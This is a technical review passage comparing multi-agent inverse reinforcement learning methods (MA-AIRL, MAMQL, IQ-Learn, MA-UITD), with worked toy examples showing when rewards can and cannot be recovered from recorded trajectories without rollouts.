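MA-AIRL and MAMQL, which Villin and Dimitrakakis adapted for comparison with their own method, infer a separate reward function for each agent. They come from research in which the learned agents can train by playing the game. An analyst who has only recorded trajectories needs to know which steps require this play and whether recorded data can replace it.

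### A discriminator for each agent

MA-AIRL descends from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a single-agent method that Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon published in 2016. GAIL trains a policy together with a classifier, the discriminator, which estimates the probability that a state and action come from the recorded trajectories rather than from the policy. The policy's reward rises with this probability.

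Song, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, extended this to Markov games under the name MAGAIL. Each agent has its own policy $\pi_i$ and its own discriminator $D_i$, and the objective is

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{D}\ \sum_i \Big(\mathbb E_{\text{rec}}\big[\log D_i(s,a_i)\big]+\mathbb E_{\pi}\big[\log(1-D_i(s,a_i))\big]\Big).$$

(Song and colleagues use the opposite convention, in which $D_i$ is high for the learned policies.) The first average is over the recorded episodes, and the second is over the current policies' behavior, which requires rollouts. In every round, the policies play a new batch of episodes together. The discriminators then take a training step to separate these episodes from the recorded ones, and the policies take a reinforcement learning step with the discriminators' output as their reward.

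The theory behind MAGAIL compares each recorded agent with a learned agent that plays alongside the recorded partners, which would also require running the partners' unknown policies. Song and colleagues instead let the learned policies play with one another, so a change in one policy alters the training data of all the others.

Interacting with the environment during training helped a great deal in the MAGAIL experiments. In *Cooperative Navigation*, three agents must cover three landmarks. With 200 recorded episodes, MAGAIL's agents averaged a return of −25.6, compared with −43.1 for behavioural clones and −13.5 for the experts. Building in the assumption that the agents share one reward raised the average return only to −23.1. Training each agent with ordinary GAIL among cloned partners gave −39.2, so most of the improvement came from letting the policies adjust to each other.

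In another test, two-legged robots carried a long plank. The experts carried a heavy plank over level ground, while the learners carried a lighter one over bumpy ground. With ten recorded expert episodes to learn from, robots trained by behavioral cloning failed 39.8% of the time and those trained by MAGAIL failed 26.2%. The recordings included no bumpy ground, but MAGAIL's robots had also trained on it directly.

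MAGAIL is less useful for inferring rewards. If training succeeds, the learned behaviour matches the recorded behaviour and the optimal discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state and action, so the reward signal contains no information about the agents' reward functions. Yu and colleagues observed this in *Cooperative Navigation*, where the correlation between MAGAIL's signal and the true reward started high and fell sharply during training.

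### Building the reward into the discriminator

Their solution in MA-AIRL was to give the discriminator a particular form:

$$D_i=\frac{\exp(f_i)}{\exp(f_i)+\pi_i(a_i\mid s)}.$$

Here $\pi_i(a_i\mid s)$ is the probability that the current learned policy gives to action $a_i$ in state $s$, and $f_i$ is a neural network. Training the discriminator changes only $f_i$. When the learned behaviour matches the recording, $D_i$ is still 0.5 everywhere, which now means that $f_i=\log\pi_i$. For the agent at the fork that goes left 80% of the time, $f_i$ is $\log 0.8\approx-0.22$ for left and $\log 0.2\approx-1.61$ for right. These differ by 1.39, the same difference in value that the softmax rule gave.

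The policy receives the reward $\log D_i-\log(1-D_i)$, which simplifies to $f_i-\log\pi_i$. This is the learned reward plus the entropy bonus of a softmax agent.

Yu and colleagues derive the formula by maximising the likelihood of the recording under their logistic best-response equilibrium. They can't write down the joint policy, so they replace it with the product of each agent's action probabilities given the others' actions. This approximation, called a pseudolikelihood, gives the right answer with enough data. It still leaves a normalising constant for each agent, which is a sum over every trajectory the game allows. MA-AIRL estimates this sum from rollouts.

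At the end of training, $f_i$ approximates the advantage of an action, meaning how much better it is than the agent's usual behaviour in that state. To get from there to a reward, MA-AIRL splits the function into two networks:

$$f_i(s,a,s')=g_i(s,a)+\gamma\,h_i(s')-h_i(s).$$

The second part has the form of potential-based shaping, so $h_i$ can absorb the long-run value of a state while $g_i$ keeps the immediate reward. Yu and colleagues cite a single-agent result that $g$ and $h$ recover the true reward and value function up to a constant under suitable assumptions. Without those assumptions, $g$ could be either the true reward or the shaped one for the animal in the tunnel. If $h$ changes by the tunnel's potential, $f$ is the same in both cases, so the discriminator can't distinguish them. A $g$ that depends only on the state can't absorb shaping so easily, but MA-AIRL's $g$ also depends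 on actions.

Yu and colleagues tested the method with 200 recorded episodes of 50 steps each, and started the policies from behavioural clones to save practice time. The average returns in two cooperative games were:

| | *Cooperative Navigation* | *Cooperative Communication* |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | −43.2 | −12.7 |
| MA-AIRL | −47.5 | −12.7 |
| MAGAIL | −52.8 | −12.8 |
| Random policies | −391.3 | −125.8 |

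In *Keep-Away*, Yu and colleagues paired learned players with experts. The expert heading for the landmark averaged −6.80 against the expert adversary, −6.92 against MAGAIL's adversary and −7.37 against MA-AIRL's, with a spread of about 0.3 between training runs. MA-AIRL's adversary thus seems to have blocked better than the recorded expert. Yu and colleagues count this as a success, and it is one if the aim is a strong player, but it also means that the learned adversary behaved differently from the recorded one.

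In *Keep-Away*, the inferred rewards had an average Pearson correlation of 0.69 with the true rewards, compared with 0.45 for MAGAIL. So the inferred rewards were only moderately accurate, even when the learned agents could practise as much as they needed.

### Why the method needs rollouts

Working out the best possible discriminator makes the role of the rollouts clearer. It outputs the frequency of a state and action in the recording, divided by the sum of the frequencies in the recording and in the rollouts. Let $d^{\text{rec}}(s)$ and $d^{\pi}(s)$ be the shares of time that the recorded and the learned agents spend in state $s$. Solving for $f_i$ gives

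$$f_i(s,a_i)=\log \pi_i^{\text{rec}}(a_i\mid s)+\log\frac{d^{\text{rec}}(s)}{d^{\pi}(s)}.$$

The first term rewards an agent for choosing the recorded actions. The second rewards it for visiting the states that the recorded agents visited. If the recorded agents spent 10% of their time in a state and the learned agents spend 5%, the second term adds $\log 2\approx0.69$ to $f_i$ there, which encourages the learned agents to visit that state more often. An agent that drifts into a state missing from the recording receives a very low reward. Behavioural cloning doesn't correct for drift in this way, but calculating the correction requires $d^{\pi}$, which depends on how the game's states change under the new policies.

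Leaving out the rollouts makes the discriminator useless, because all of its examples then come from the recording and it can classify them perfectly by making $f_i$ as large as possible everywhere. Drawing alternative actions from the learned policy in recorded states makes the two state frequencies equal, so the second term disappears. $f_i$ is then just the logarithm of the recorded choice frequencies, and the method reduces to behavioural cloning. The split into $g_i$ and $h_i$ also fails, because the recording doesn't show which state an alternative action would have led to.

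A model of the game fitted to the recorded trajectories can replace the game itself, as in Zeng and colleagues' single-agent method. However, half-trained policies choose many joint actions that don't appear in those trajectories.

Even with a simulator, alternating between discriminator and policy updates can be unstable, because each update changes the other's target. In a simplified version, a learned hunter chooses stag 20 percentage points too often. In each round, the discriminator raises the penalty on stag by half the current excess, and the policy then cuts the excess by half the penalty. The penalty goes from 0 to 10, 17.5 and 20.6, while the excess falls from 20 to 15, 6.3 and −4.1. The penalty is near its peak when the hunter has stopped choosing stag too often, so he overshoots. By the sixth round he chooses it about 20 points too rarely, and the cycle repeats in the other direction.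 Smaller steps only slow the cycle down. The entropy bonus in the real objective dampens such cycles, but a Markov game has several discriminators and policies, all of which affect the states that the others are trained on.

Adversarial methods also have trouble with episodes that can end early. According to *LS-IQ* (2023), they implicitly assign zero reward after the episode ends, which biases the learned agents towards prolonging the episode or cutting it short, depending on the variant. For example, if every step earns a positive reward and collecting a purple gem ends the game, two players may earn more by standing next to the gem than by collecting it.

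### One function for both policy and reward

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, blame much of the difficulty of adversarial methods on learning the reward and the policy as two separate functions. Their single-agent method learns one Q-function and calculates both from it. They start from the usual maximum-entropy objective,

$$\max_r\ \min_\pi\ \ \mathbb E_{\text{rec}}[r(s,a)]-\mathbb E_{\pi}[r(s,a)]-H(\pi)-\psi(r),$$

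where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy, $\psi$ is a penalty that keeps the rewards from growing without limit, and the averages give later steps less weight. The objective looks for a reward under which the recorded behaviour does better than any other policy. In its usual form, it requires a new policy for every candidate reward.

The derivation takes three steps, here with the rationality parameter fixed at 1. First, the Bellman equation, which normally gives the Q-function for a known reward, also works in reverse:

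$$r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

Garg and colleagues prove that for any fixed policy, each reward function corresponds to exactly one Q-function and vice versa. Searching over Q-functions is therefore equivalent to searching over rewards.

Second, the best policy for a given Q-function is the softmax policy, and its soft value is $V(s)=\log\sum_a\exp Q(s,a)$. This solves the inner minimisation without training.

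Third, the soft value of the starting state is by definition the discounted reward and entropy that the softmax policy collects from there. The two terms that involve $\pi$ therefore reduce to $(1-\gamma)$ times the average value of the starting states, and what remains is

$$\max_Q\ \ \mathbb E_{\text{rec}}\big[\varphi(r_Q(s,a))\big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E_{s_0}[V(s_0)], \qquad \varphi(x)=x-\frac{x^2}{4\alpha}.$$

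The function $\varphi$ subtracts a penalty from the reward. One possible penalty is on the reward's square, and a larger $\alpha$ makes it weaker. The first term of the objective raises the rewards of recorded actions. The second lowers the value of all actions available from the start, including those the agent did not take. The objective is concave in $Q$, so it has a single peak, and training involves no adversary.

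The idea of writing the reward in terms of the Q-function predates *IQ-Learn*. *LS-IQ* traces it to ValueDICE, but Garg and colleagues point out that ValueDICE still trains its policy and Q-function against each other.

### The form that uses recorded data alone

Nothing in this objective requires rollouts, because the recording includes its own starting states. In practice, Garg and colleagues found that the networks overfitted to those few states. They replaced the second term using a telescoping sum: for data from any policy, the average of $V(s)-\gamma V(s')$ equals $(1-\gamma)$ times the average starting value. The online form of *IQ-Learn* takes half of this data from rollouts and half from the recording. The offline form takes all of it from the recording, which turns the objective into

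$$\min_Q\ -\mathbb E_{\text{rec}}\big[Q(s,a)-V(s)\big]+\frac{1}{4\alpha}\,\mathbb E_{\text{rec}}\big[r_Q(s,a)^2\big].$$

Since $Q(s,a)-V(s)$ is the softmax policy's log-probability of the recorded action, the first term is ordinary behavioural cloning. The game's dynamics affect only the second term, which penalises large rewards.

That penalty therefore determines which of the many possible rewards the method returns. The agent at the fork goes left 80% of the time, and its journey ends after either choice. With a very weak penalty, the offline form gives a reward of 0.28 for left and −1.11 for right. The difference is the correct 1.39, and the average over the recorded choices is zero. That average would be zero even if the agent had earned 10 for left and 8.61 for right. With $\alpha=1$, the rewards are 0.19 and −0.77, a difference of only 0.96, and the learned policy goes left 72% of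 the time instead of 80%. The objective's single peak makes optimisation easier but doesn't remove the ambiguity that Cao and colleagues described.

In offline tests of inverse Q-learning, one recorded episode was enough for expert performance on *Acrobot*, a swinging-arm task, and nearly expert performance on *CartPole*, where a cart balances a pole. The best-known figure for the method's inferred rewards is a 0.99 correlation with the true rewards on *Hopper*, a simulated robot task that Garg and colleagues used to test the online form. They also warn that the inferred rewards depend on the environment's dynamics and so may be wrong after the environment changes.

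### One recorded transition

The reverse Bellman equation needs the average value of the next state, but a recorded transition contains only one next state. Suppose a mouse crosses a narrow ledge, and the learned Q-value of crossing is 5. On the far side it has two actions, with Q-values of 4 and 3, so the soft value there is $\log(e^4+e^3)\approx4.31$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the reward for crossing comes out as

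$$5-0.9\times4.31\approx1.12.$$

One time in ten, though, the mouse falls off and lands in a place where its two actions have Q-values of 1 and 0, which gives a soft value of about 1.31. The same calculation for this transition is

$$5-0.9\times1.31\approx3.82.$$

Although the fall is bad luck, it appears to give the mouse more than three times as much reward as a safe crossing. This happens because the Q-value of 5 is an average over safe crossings and falls. After a fall, the future is worth much less than that average, so the immediate reward has to be larger to satisfy the equation.

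Averaging the next state's value over both outcomes before computing the reward removes the error. The expected value is $0.9\times4.31+0.1\times1.31\approx4.01$, so the correct reward is 1.39. The rewards computed separately for each outcome also average to 1.39 if exactly a tenth of the recorded crossings end in a fall, but their average rises to 1.66 if two out of ten happen to.

More data corrects this average but not the penalty in the objective, which squares the reward. The square of the correct reward is 1.93. If the algorithm instead squares the reward computed from each transition and then averages, it gets 2.58, however many transitions there are. The excess comes from the difference in value between the two possible next states. Training can reduce it by making those values more alike, which distorts the Q-function.

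### MAMQL: averaging over the other agents

In a game, this noise may come from another player's decision. Suppose a hunter walks towards the stag and his partner usually joins him. On the rare days when the partner turns back, the reverse Bellman equation gives the hunter a higher reward, as if he preferred to be left alone.

Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, adapt *IQ-Learn* to Markov games. Their method, MAMQL, learns each agent's marginalised value $\bar Q_i(s,a_i)$ and uses its softmax as the agent's policy. With the other policies held fixed, the reverse Bellman equation gives the agent's averaged reward:

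$$\bar r_i(s,a_i)=\bar Q_i(s,a_i)-\gamma\,\mathbb E_{a_{-i},\,s'}\big[V_i(s')\big].$$

The loss for agent $i$ is the *IQ-Learn* objective with the sign reversed and $\alpha=1$:

$$\min_{\bar Q_i}\ (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E_{s_0}[V_i(s_0)]-\mathbb E_{\text{rec}}\big[\bar r_i(s,a_i)-\tfrac14\,\bar r_i(s,a_i)^2\big].$$

Learning $\bar Q_i$ directly keeps the problem small, because it has one value for each of the agent's own actions rather than one for every joint action. (If the agents all share one reward, a single Q-function for the whole team is another option.)

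MAMQL would have to consider every combination of the other agents' actions to calculate the expectation in the averaged reward exactly. Haynam and colleagues use the one recorded next state instead. They call this estimate biased, but expect it to be acceptable once the learned partners act much like the recorded ones. Even then, the squared penalty remains a problem, as in the example of the mouse on the ledge.

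Haynam and colleagues note that the loss allows offline learning, but they got better results from an online version and used that in their experiments. It needs data from outside the recording in two places:

| Step | Published version | Substitute from the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the starting value | Average of $V_i(s)-\gamma V_i(s')$ over rollouts | The same average over recorded transitions |
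| Reconstructing the reward | States and actions from rollouts | Recorded states and actions |

The first substitution turns the loss into behavioural cloning for each agent, plus the penalty on its averaged reward. The learned values for actions that are rare or absent in the recording then depend mostly on the penalty and on how the network generalises.

MAMQL also requires a finite list of actions, because it sums over every action to compute its softmax policy and soft value. *IQ-Learn* handles continuous actions, such as a steering angle, by training a separate policy network to approximate the softmax, but MAMQL has no version that does this.

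### From the averaged reward to a reward for joint actions

The averaged reward doesn't specify what an agent earns for each combination of actions. MAMQL therefore trains another network, $R_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})$, to reproduce the averages, by minimising

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}\Big[\big(\bar r_i(s,a_i)-\mathbb E_{a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i}}[R_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})]\big)^2\Big]+\beta(R_i),$$

where $\beta$ is a regularisation term. Many reward functions make the first part zero, so the regularisation and the structure of the network choose among them.

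In the stag hunt, suppose that hunter 1's partner chooses stag 89% of the time, as in the earlier equilibrium. Hunter 1's true average reward is then 2.67 for stag and 0.11 for hare. Suppose also that the analyst knows both numbers exactly, and that the regularisation prefers small squared payoffs. The best solution is:

| Hunter 1, partner | True payoff to hunter 1 | Reconstructed payoff |
|---|---|---|
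| stag, stag | 3 | 2.95 |
| stag, hare | 0 | 0.37 |
| hare, stag | 0 | 0.12 |
| hare, hare | 1 | 0.02 |

The payoff for the most common outcome is almost right, and both averages are exact. But hunter 1 now does better hunting stag even when his partner hunts hare, so both hunting hare is no longer an equilibrium. Rollouts don't help, because the learned partner also chooses stag 89% of the time.

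### MAMQL's own experiments

Haynam and colleagues tested MAMQL in three simulated games. In their version of *Gems*, two players have 45 moves on a grid to collect gems. In *Overcooked*, two cooks have 50 steps to prepare and deliver onion soup, and both earn 10 for each delivery. The third game is a road junction where each of four cars earns 2 for reaching its destination and loses 4 in a collision. One baseline applied *IQ-Learn* to each agent separately, and another gave each agent a Q-function over joint actions. The average returns were:

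| | *Gems* (each player) | *Overcooked* | Junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| *IQ-Learn*, joint actions | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| *IQ-Learn*, separate agents | 8.65 | 0 | −1.14 |
| Behavioural cloning | 4.55 and 4.35 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

MAMQL nearly matched the experts in two games and got about half their reward in *Overcooked*. In *Gems*, its players picked up private gems on the way to the purple ones, whereas players with joint-action Q-functions went only for purple gems. Comparing the three inverse Q-learning methods suggests that averaging over the partners' actions works better than ignoring them or adding them as inputs.

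MA-AIRL did no better than cloning in any of these games, although it had come close to the experts in Yu and colleagues' tests. Its ranking against MAMQL also varied from game to game in the 2026 comparison by Zhang and colleagues. These differences suggest that one set of scores is limited evidence of how well an adversarial method performs.

The evidence about MAMQL's rewards is weaker than the evidence about its returns. Haynam and colleagues report that its mean squared error against the true rewards was between 3 and 300 times lower than that of the baselines. But a reward that is double the true one, or shifted by a constant, can have a large squared error and still imply the same preferences between policies. Haynam and colleagues also measured the error on trajectories from training. In *Gems*, the experts had learned with an extra reward for approaching purple gems, so even a reward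 that explained their behaviour perfectly might have differed from the game's actual reward.

All of MAMQL's scores also depend on running new episodes during training. It needed about 13,000 episodes to converge in *Gems*, 4,000 in *Overcooked* and 10,000 at the junction, compared with 100,000 in each game for MA-AIRL. This is a considerable reduction for a researcher with a simulator, but a researcher who has only a recording of two mice cannot run even 4,000 new episodes.

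## Successor features learned from fixed joint data

Zhang and colleagues' MA-UITD infers a separate reward function for each agent from recordings, without running new episodes. It adapts inverse temporal-difference learning (ITD), which treats each recorded agent as acting alone.

### Several agents, one set of features

Filos, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *PsiPhi-Learning*, wanted a self-driving car to learn from the drivers around it. These drivers have different destinations and habits, but they share the same roads. ITD therefore splits the reward of driver $k$ into two parts:

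$$r^k(s,a)=\Phi(s,a)^\top w^k.$$

All drivers share the feature vector $\Phi(s,a)$, and the preference vector $w^k$ holds the weight driver $k$ gives each feature. ITD learns both from the recording. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that a weighted sum of features can represent any reward, because one of the features could be the reward itself.

The successor features of an action are the expected discounted sum of the features that follow it:

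$$\Psi^k(s,a)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Phi(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big].$$

Weighting the successor features $\Psi^k$ by agent $k$'s preferences $w^k$ gives the agent's Q-function, $Q^k(s,a)=\Psi^k(s,a)^\top w^k$. For example, if an action leads to a discounted total of 2 red coins and 1 green coin, an agent with weights of 1 for red and 3 for green values it at 5.

ITD alternates between two steps. The first adjusts $\Psi^k$ and $w^k$ so that a softmax over $\Psi^{k\top}w^k$ makes the recorded actions likely. The second reduces the difference between $\Psi^k(s_t,a_t)$ and $\Phi(s_t,a_t)+\gamma\Psi^k(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$ across consecutive time steps in the recording. Ordinary temporal-difference learning fits values to known rewards, whereas ITD fits values to the recorded actions and then fits rewards to those values.

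With a single agent and a single feature, ITD finds a Q-function whose softmax matches the recorded actions, then subtracts the discounted next value to get the reward. *IQ-Learn* does something similar, but its soft values include an entropy bonus, while ITD uses the value of the next recorded action. Filos and colleagues prove that ITD recovers the true reward only up to a constant multiplier and potential-based shaping, so it does not reduce the single-agent ambiguity.

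Filos and colleagues tested the inferred rewards by training new agents on them and scoring the agents so that 1 matches training on the true reward. ITD scored 0.92 on a simulated roundabout, 0.77 in a coin-collecting game and 0.35 in a harder game played from images, compared with 0.81, 0.69 and 0.37 for behavioural cloning. In the coin game, three of the learned features responded mainly to red, green and yellow coins, although the algorithm was given no indication that coins mattered. The authors left out strategic settings, where an agent has to reason about how others will respond.

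### Averaging over the partners

MA-UITD makes two changes for Markov games. First, the reward depends only on the state that the agents reach:

$$r_i(s')=\Phi(s')^\top w_i.$$

All agents share $\Phi$, and each has its own $w_i$. Because $s'$ describes all the agents, each agent's reward can still depend on, for example, the distance between two mice.

The second change is that the successor features average over the other agents' actions. Let $\mu_i(a_{-i}\mid s)$ be agent $i$'s belief about what the others will do. Its belief-conditioned successor features are

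$$\bar\Psi_i(s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\mu_i(a_{-i}\mid s)\,\Psi_i(s,a_i,a_{-i}),$$

and multiplying them by $w_i$ gives the marginalised value $\bar Q_i(s,a_i)$. The agent then chooses by the softmax rule:

$$\pi_i(a_i\mid s)\propto\exp\!\big(\lambda_i\,\bar\Psi_i(s,a_i)^\top w_i\big).$$

The definition allows agents to hold any beliefs about each other. The model is a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) if everyone's expectations match what the others actually do, and a level-$k$ model if everyone expects the others to reason one level less deeply than they do themselves. Zhang and colleagues favor the approach mainly because its formula represents preferences and expectations separately.

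### The losses

With a finite list of actions, the behavioural loss is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions under the softmax rule. With continuous actions, such as the distance and direction of a mouse's next step, the softmax would need an integral over every possible action. Zhang and colleagues avoid it with noise-contrastive estimation, which trains the model to pick the recorded action $a^+$ out of a line-up with $K$ alternatives. The alternatives $a^-_1,\dots,a^-_K$ come from a proposal distribution $\nu_i$. With $q(a)=\bar\Psi_i(s,a)^\top w_i$, the loss is the average of

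$$-\log\frac{\exp(q(a^+)/\tau)}{\exp(q(a^+)/\tau)+\sum_{k=1}^K\exp(q(a^-_k)/\tau)}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ takes the place of the rationality parameter.

The temporal-difference loss comes from the recursion that successor features have to satisfy:

$$\bar\Psi_i(s,a_i)=\mathbb E\big[\Phi(s')+\gamma\,\bar\Psi_i(s',a_i')\big].$$

The expectation covers the other agents' current actions, the next state and agent $i$'s own next action. Calculating it would take a model of the other agents, a model of the transitions and agent $i$'s policy. But each pair of consecutive steps in the recording already contains one sample of all three. MA-UITD therefore minimises the average over the recording of

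$$\big\|\bar\Psi_i(s_t,a_{i,t})-\Phi(s_{t+1})-\gamma\,\bar\Psi_i(s_{t+1},a_{i,t+1})\big\|^2.$$

For fixed $\Phi$, the best value of $\bar\Psi_i(s,a_i)$ under a squared loss is the average of the sampled targets. Fitting many transitions therefore averages the targets without a model. The method also uses the recorded next action instead of searching for the best one, so it needs no separate policy training.

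### One update by hand

Suppose a mouse can turn left or right. In one recorded step it turns right and ends up next to its partner, but not at the food. The two features are being at the food and being near the partner, and the mouse's current preference vector is $(2,1)$. The successor features are $(0.4,1.2)$ for right and $(0.9,0.2)$ for left, so each action is worth 2 and the model gives each a probability of 0.5.

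With a learning rate of 0.1 and $\tau=1$, the behavioural step adds $0.1\times0.5\times(2,1)=(0.1,0.05)$ to the successor features of right and subtracts the same vector from those of left. It also moves the preference vector by $0.05$ times the difference between the two actions' successor features.

For the temporal-difference step, let the state reached have features $(0,1)$ and the next recorded action have successor features $(1.0,0.5)$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the target is

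$$(0,1)+0.9\times(1.0,0.5)=(0.90,1.45).$$

The successor features of the action right are now $(0.50,1.25)$, which is $(0.40,0.20)$ too low. The step raises them by a fifth of that gap and lowers the features of the next state by the same amount. It does not change the next action's successor features, because they come from a slowly updated copy of the network that the algorithm treats as fixed.

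| | Start | After the behavioural step | After the temporal-difference step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor features, right | (0.40, 1.20) | (0.50, 1.25) | (0.58, 1.29) |
| Successor features, left | (0.90, 0.20) | (0.80, 0.15) | (0.80, 0.15) |
| Preference vector | (2, 1) | (1.975, 1.05) | (1.975, 1.05) |
| Features of the state reached | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−0.08, 0.96) |
| Reward for the state reached | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.85 |
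| Probability of turning right | 50% | 64% | 68% |

The example leaves out a small penalty that pushes unneeded preference weights towards zero, and the second mouse, whose transitions also change the shared features. After many such updates, the inferred reward for agent $i$ in state $s$ is $\Phi(s)^\top w_i$. The features and weights have no fixed meaning on their own, because doubling a feature and halving every agent's weight on it leaves the rewards unchanged.

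### The optimum of the contrastive loss

The contrastive loss learns the softmax rule correctly only for some proposal distributions. Shuffle the recorded action among its alternatives and ask which candidate is the recorded one. If it is candidate $j$, then $a_j$ came from the agent's policy and the rest came from $\nu_i$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of this is

$$\frac{\pi_i(a_j\mid s)/\nu_i(a_j\mid s)}{\sum_{k}\pi_i(a_k\mid s)/\nu_i(a_k\mid s)}.$$

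The loss is smallest when the model's probabilities equal these for every possible line-up, which requires

$$\frac{q(a)}{\tau}=\log\frac{\pi_i(a\mid s)}{\nu_i(a\mid s)}+c(s),$$

where $c(s)$ is any function of the state. *Revisiting Energy Based Models as Policies* (2023) proves this for a loss of the same form. The softmax rule needs $q(a)/\tau$ to be $\log\pi_i(a\mid s)$ plus a function of the state, so the two agree only if the proposals are uniform.

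Zhang and colleagues' proposals are not uniform. For each alternative, they pick a recorded transition at random and take the agent's action from it, so $\nu_i$ is the agent's overall action frequency. As Ma and Collins (2018) explain in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, the score then measures how much more common an action is in this state than in general. (Statisticians call this pointwise mutual information.)

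The mouse at the fork shows how much this can matter, even with only two actions. It goes left 80% of the time, so left should score 1.39 more than right. The contrastive loss gives a different answer depending on what the mouse does elsewhere:

| Left turns in the whole record | Score of left minus right | Left turns at the fork under the learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.39 | 80% |
| 80% | 0 | 50% |
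| 95% | −1.56 | 17% |

In the last row, the mouse turns left less often at the fork than elsewhere, and the method infers a preference for the right-hand path. Using more alternatives doesn't change this optimum.

The learned policy has the same error. To run the policy, Zhang and colleagues spread 256 candidate actions evenly over the allowed range and choose among them by a softmax over the scores, without correcting for the proposals. Drawing the candidates from the recorded actions would cancel the error in the policy, but not in the rewards. If a mouse usually takes short steps, the loss overstates the value of long ones, and fitting the temporal-difference loss then attributes that value to the places where long steps lead.

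One solution is to subtract $\log\nu_i(a\mid s)$ from each score inside the loss, which makes $q(a)/\tau$ equal to $\log\pi_i(a\mid s)$ plus a function of the state. Ma and Collins prove that this corrected version converges to the right policy with any number of alternatives, provided the model can represent that policy. For continuous actions, the correction requires estimating the density of the recorded actions. Uniform proposals need no correction, though *Revisiting Energy Based Models as Policies* warns that uninformative proposals can stall training when actions have many dimensions. The actions in the mouse study have only two dimensions, so uniform proposals may well be practical there.

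The problem affects only the continuous version, because the likelihood loss for discrete actions compares the recorded action with all the others. In simulations, the continuous version's rewards still correlated positively with the true rewards, so the error does not remove all information about them.

### When the next state depends on chance

Recorded transitions give a correct average for the successor features, but single samples bias the reward features $\Phi$, which MA-UITD trains on the same loss. In MA-UITD, $\Phi$ depends on the state reached, so it can fit each outcome separately, whereas in ITD it depends on the action, so its best value averages over all outcomes of that action.

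Return to the mouse on the narrow ledge. Crossing has a Q-value of 5. The mouse's next action is worth 3.73 on average after a safe crossing and 0.73 after a fall, which happens one time in ten. With a single feature of weight 1, ITD assigns the crossing a reward of

$$5-0.9\times(0.9\times3.73+0.1\times0.73)\approx1.91.$$

If the mouse reaches the far side and the place below only by this crossing, MA-UITD's loss is smallest when the far side has a reward of $5-0.9\times3.73\approx1.64$ and the place below has $5-0.9\times0.73\approx4.34$. The unlucky outcome looks like something the mouse wants, as it did in *IQ-Learn*'s reconstruction from single transitions. More data doesn't help, because the loss is lower for these rewards than for the true ones.

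In a game, a partner's unpredictable choice has the same effect. Take one round of the stag hunt and let the final state record both hunters' choices, which is how Zhang and colleagues suggest representing one-shot games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The features of each outcome then have to match both hunters' successor features as closely as possible, and the best compromise is the average:

$$\Phi(a_1,a_2)=\tfrac12\big[\bar\Psi_1(a_1)+\bar\Psi_2(a_2)\big].$$

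Every reward built from these features is separable, and no separable reward can represent the stag hunt. Training would move a model away from the true payoffs even if it had enough features to describe them exactly.

The bias is small when the current state and the agent's action largely determine the next state. In a video of two mice, neither animal moves far between frames, so the next state is easy to predict from the current one. The inferred reward can then depend on the partner through its current position. The bias is larger when observations are far apart in time or partners make sudden all-or-nothing choices.

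### Values without rewards behind them

In the worked update, the temporal-difference step didn't change the successor features for turning left, because the mouse had turned right. If a mouse never turns left in some state, only the behavioural loss affects the value of turning left there. That loss only lowers the value, and no recorded outcome links the low value to a reward.

If a mouse always turns left at a fork, a reward of zero everywhere can fit its behaviour perfectly. Suppose the reward features are zero, turning left has successor features of zero, and turning right has a value of −10. The temporal-difference loss is then exactly zero, and the model predicts a left turn with a probability above 99.99%. But a mouse that acted on this reward would have no reason to prefer either direction. The policy read from the successor features can thus closely copy the recorded behaviour even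 if the reward explains none of it. Zhang and colleagues derive their continuous policies from successor-feature scores rather than by training new policies on the inferred rewards, so the returns of these policies are weak evidence about the rewards.

Softmax agents sometimes take inferior actions, which helps because the data then includes the outcomes of those actions. But *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a single softmax agent's reward can be recovered only up to shaping and up to arbitrary changes at state-action pairs that its policy never visits. In a continuous recording, hardly any exact pair occurs twice, so the method's inferences about alternatives to a recorded action depend on how the neural network generalises from similar situations. Zhang and colleagues warn similarly about rewards in states that the recording doesn't cover.

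### Rewards only for states reached

Restricting rewards to the state reached removes some of the remaining ambiguity. For the animal walking through a tunnel to its food, the shaped reward was 0.9 for entering the tunnel and −0.1 for staying in it. Both actions end in the tunnel, so a reward for the state reached has to be the same for both, and this rules out the shaped version. (The recording must include an animal that lingers in the tunnel.)

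Cao and colleagues give exact conditions under which a single softmax policy determines an action-independent reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that this result assumes such a reward exists. The conditions can also fail in a game, because an agent usually cannot immediately influence where its partner goes.

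Suppose that a follower mouse always moves to where the leader was one step earlier. The leader gets a reward of 1 whenever the follower is at a feeder and −0.9 whenever the leader itself is there. Each visit by the leader therefore gives it −0.9 on arrival and 1 a step later, which is worth 0.9 after discounting. The two cancel, so this leader behaves exactly like one that is indifferent to both its own and the follower's feeder visits. Both reward functions depend only on the state reached, and no recording of this pair can distinguish them.

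If the true reward depends on the action, the restriction introduces errors. For example, a mouse may prefer walking to running because running is tiring. If both take it to the same place, a reward that depends only on place predicts no preference. Zhang and colleagues note that adding the action to the recorded outcome solves this, but the larger state brings back some of the ambiguity that the restriction removed.

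The analyst further restricts the reward by choosing the inputs of the feature network. In *Simple Spread*, that network receives only the two agents' distances to the landmarks and to each other, whereas the successor features also use positions and velocities. These distances suit the known task. In an animal experiment, nobody knows in advance which variables matter to the animal, so the choice of inputs is a hypothesis about its preferences.

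### Beliefs taken from the record

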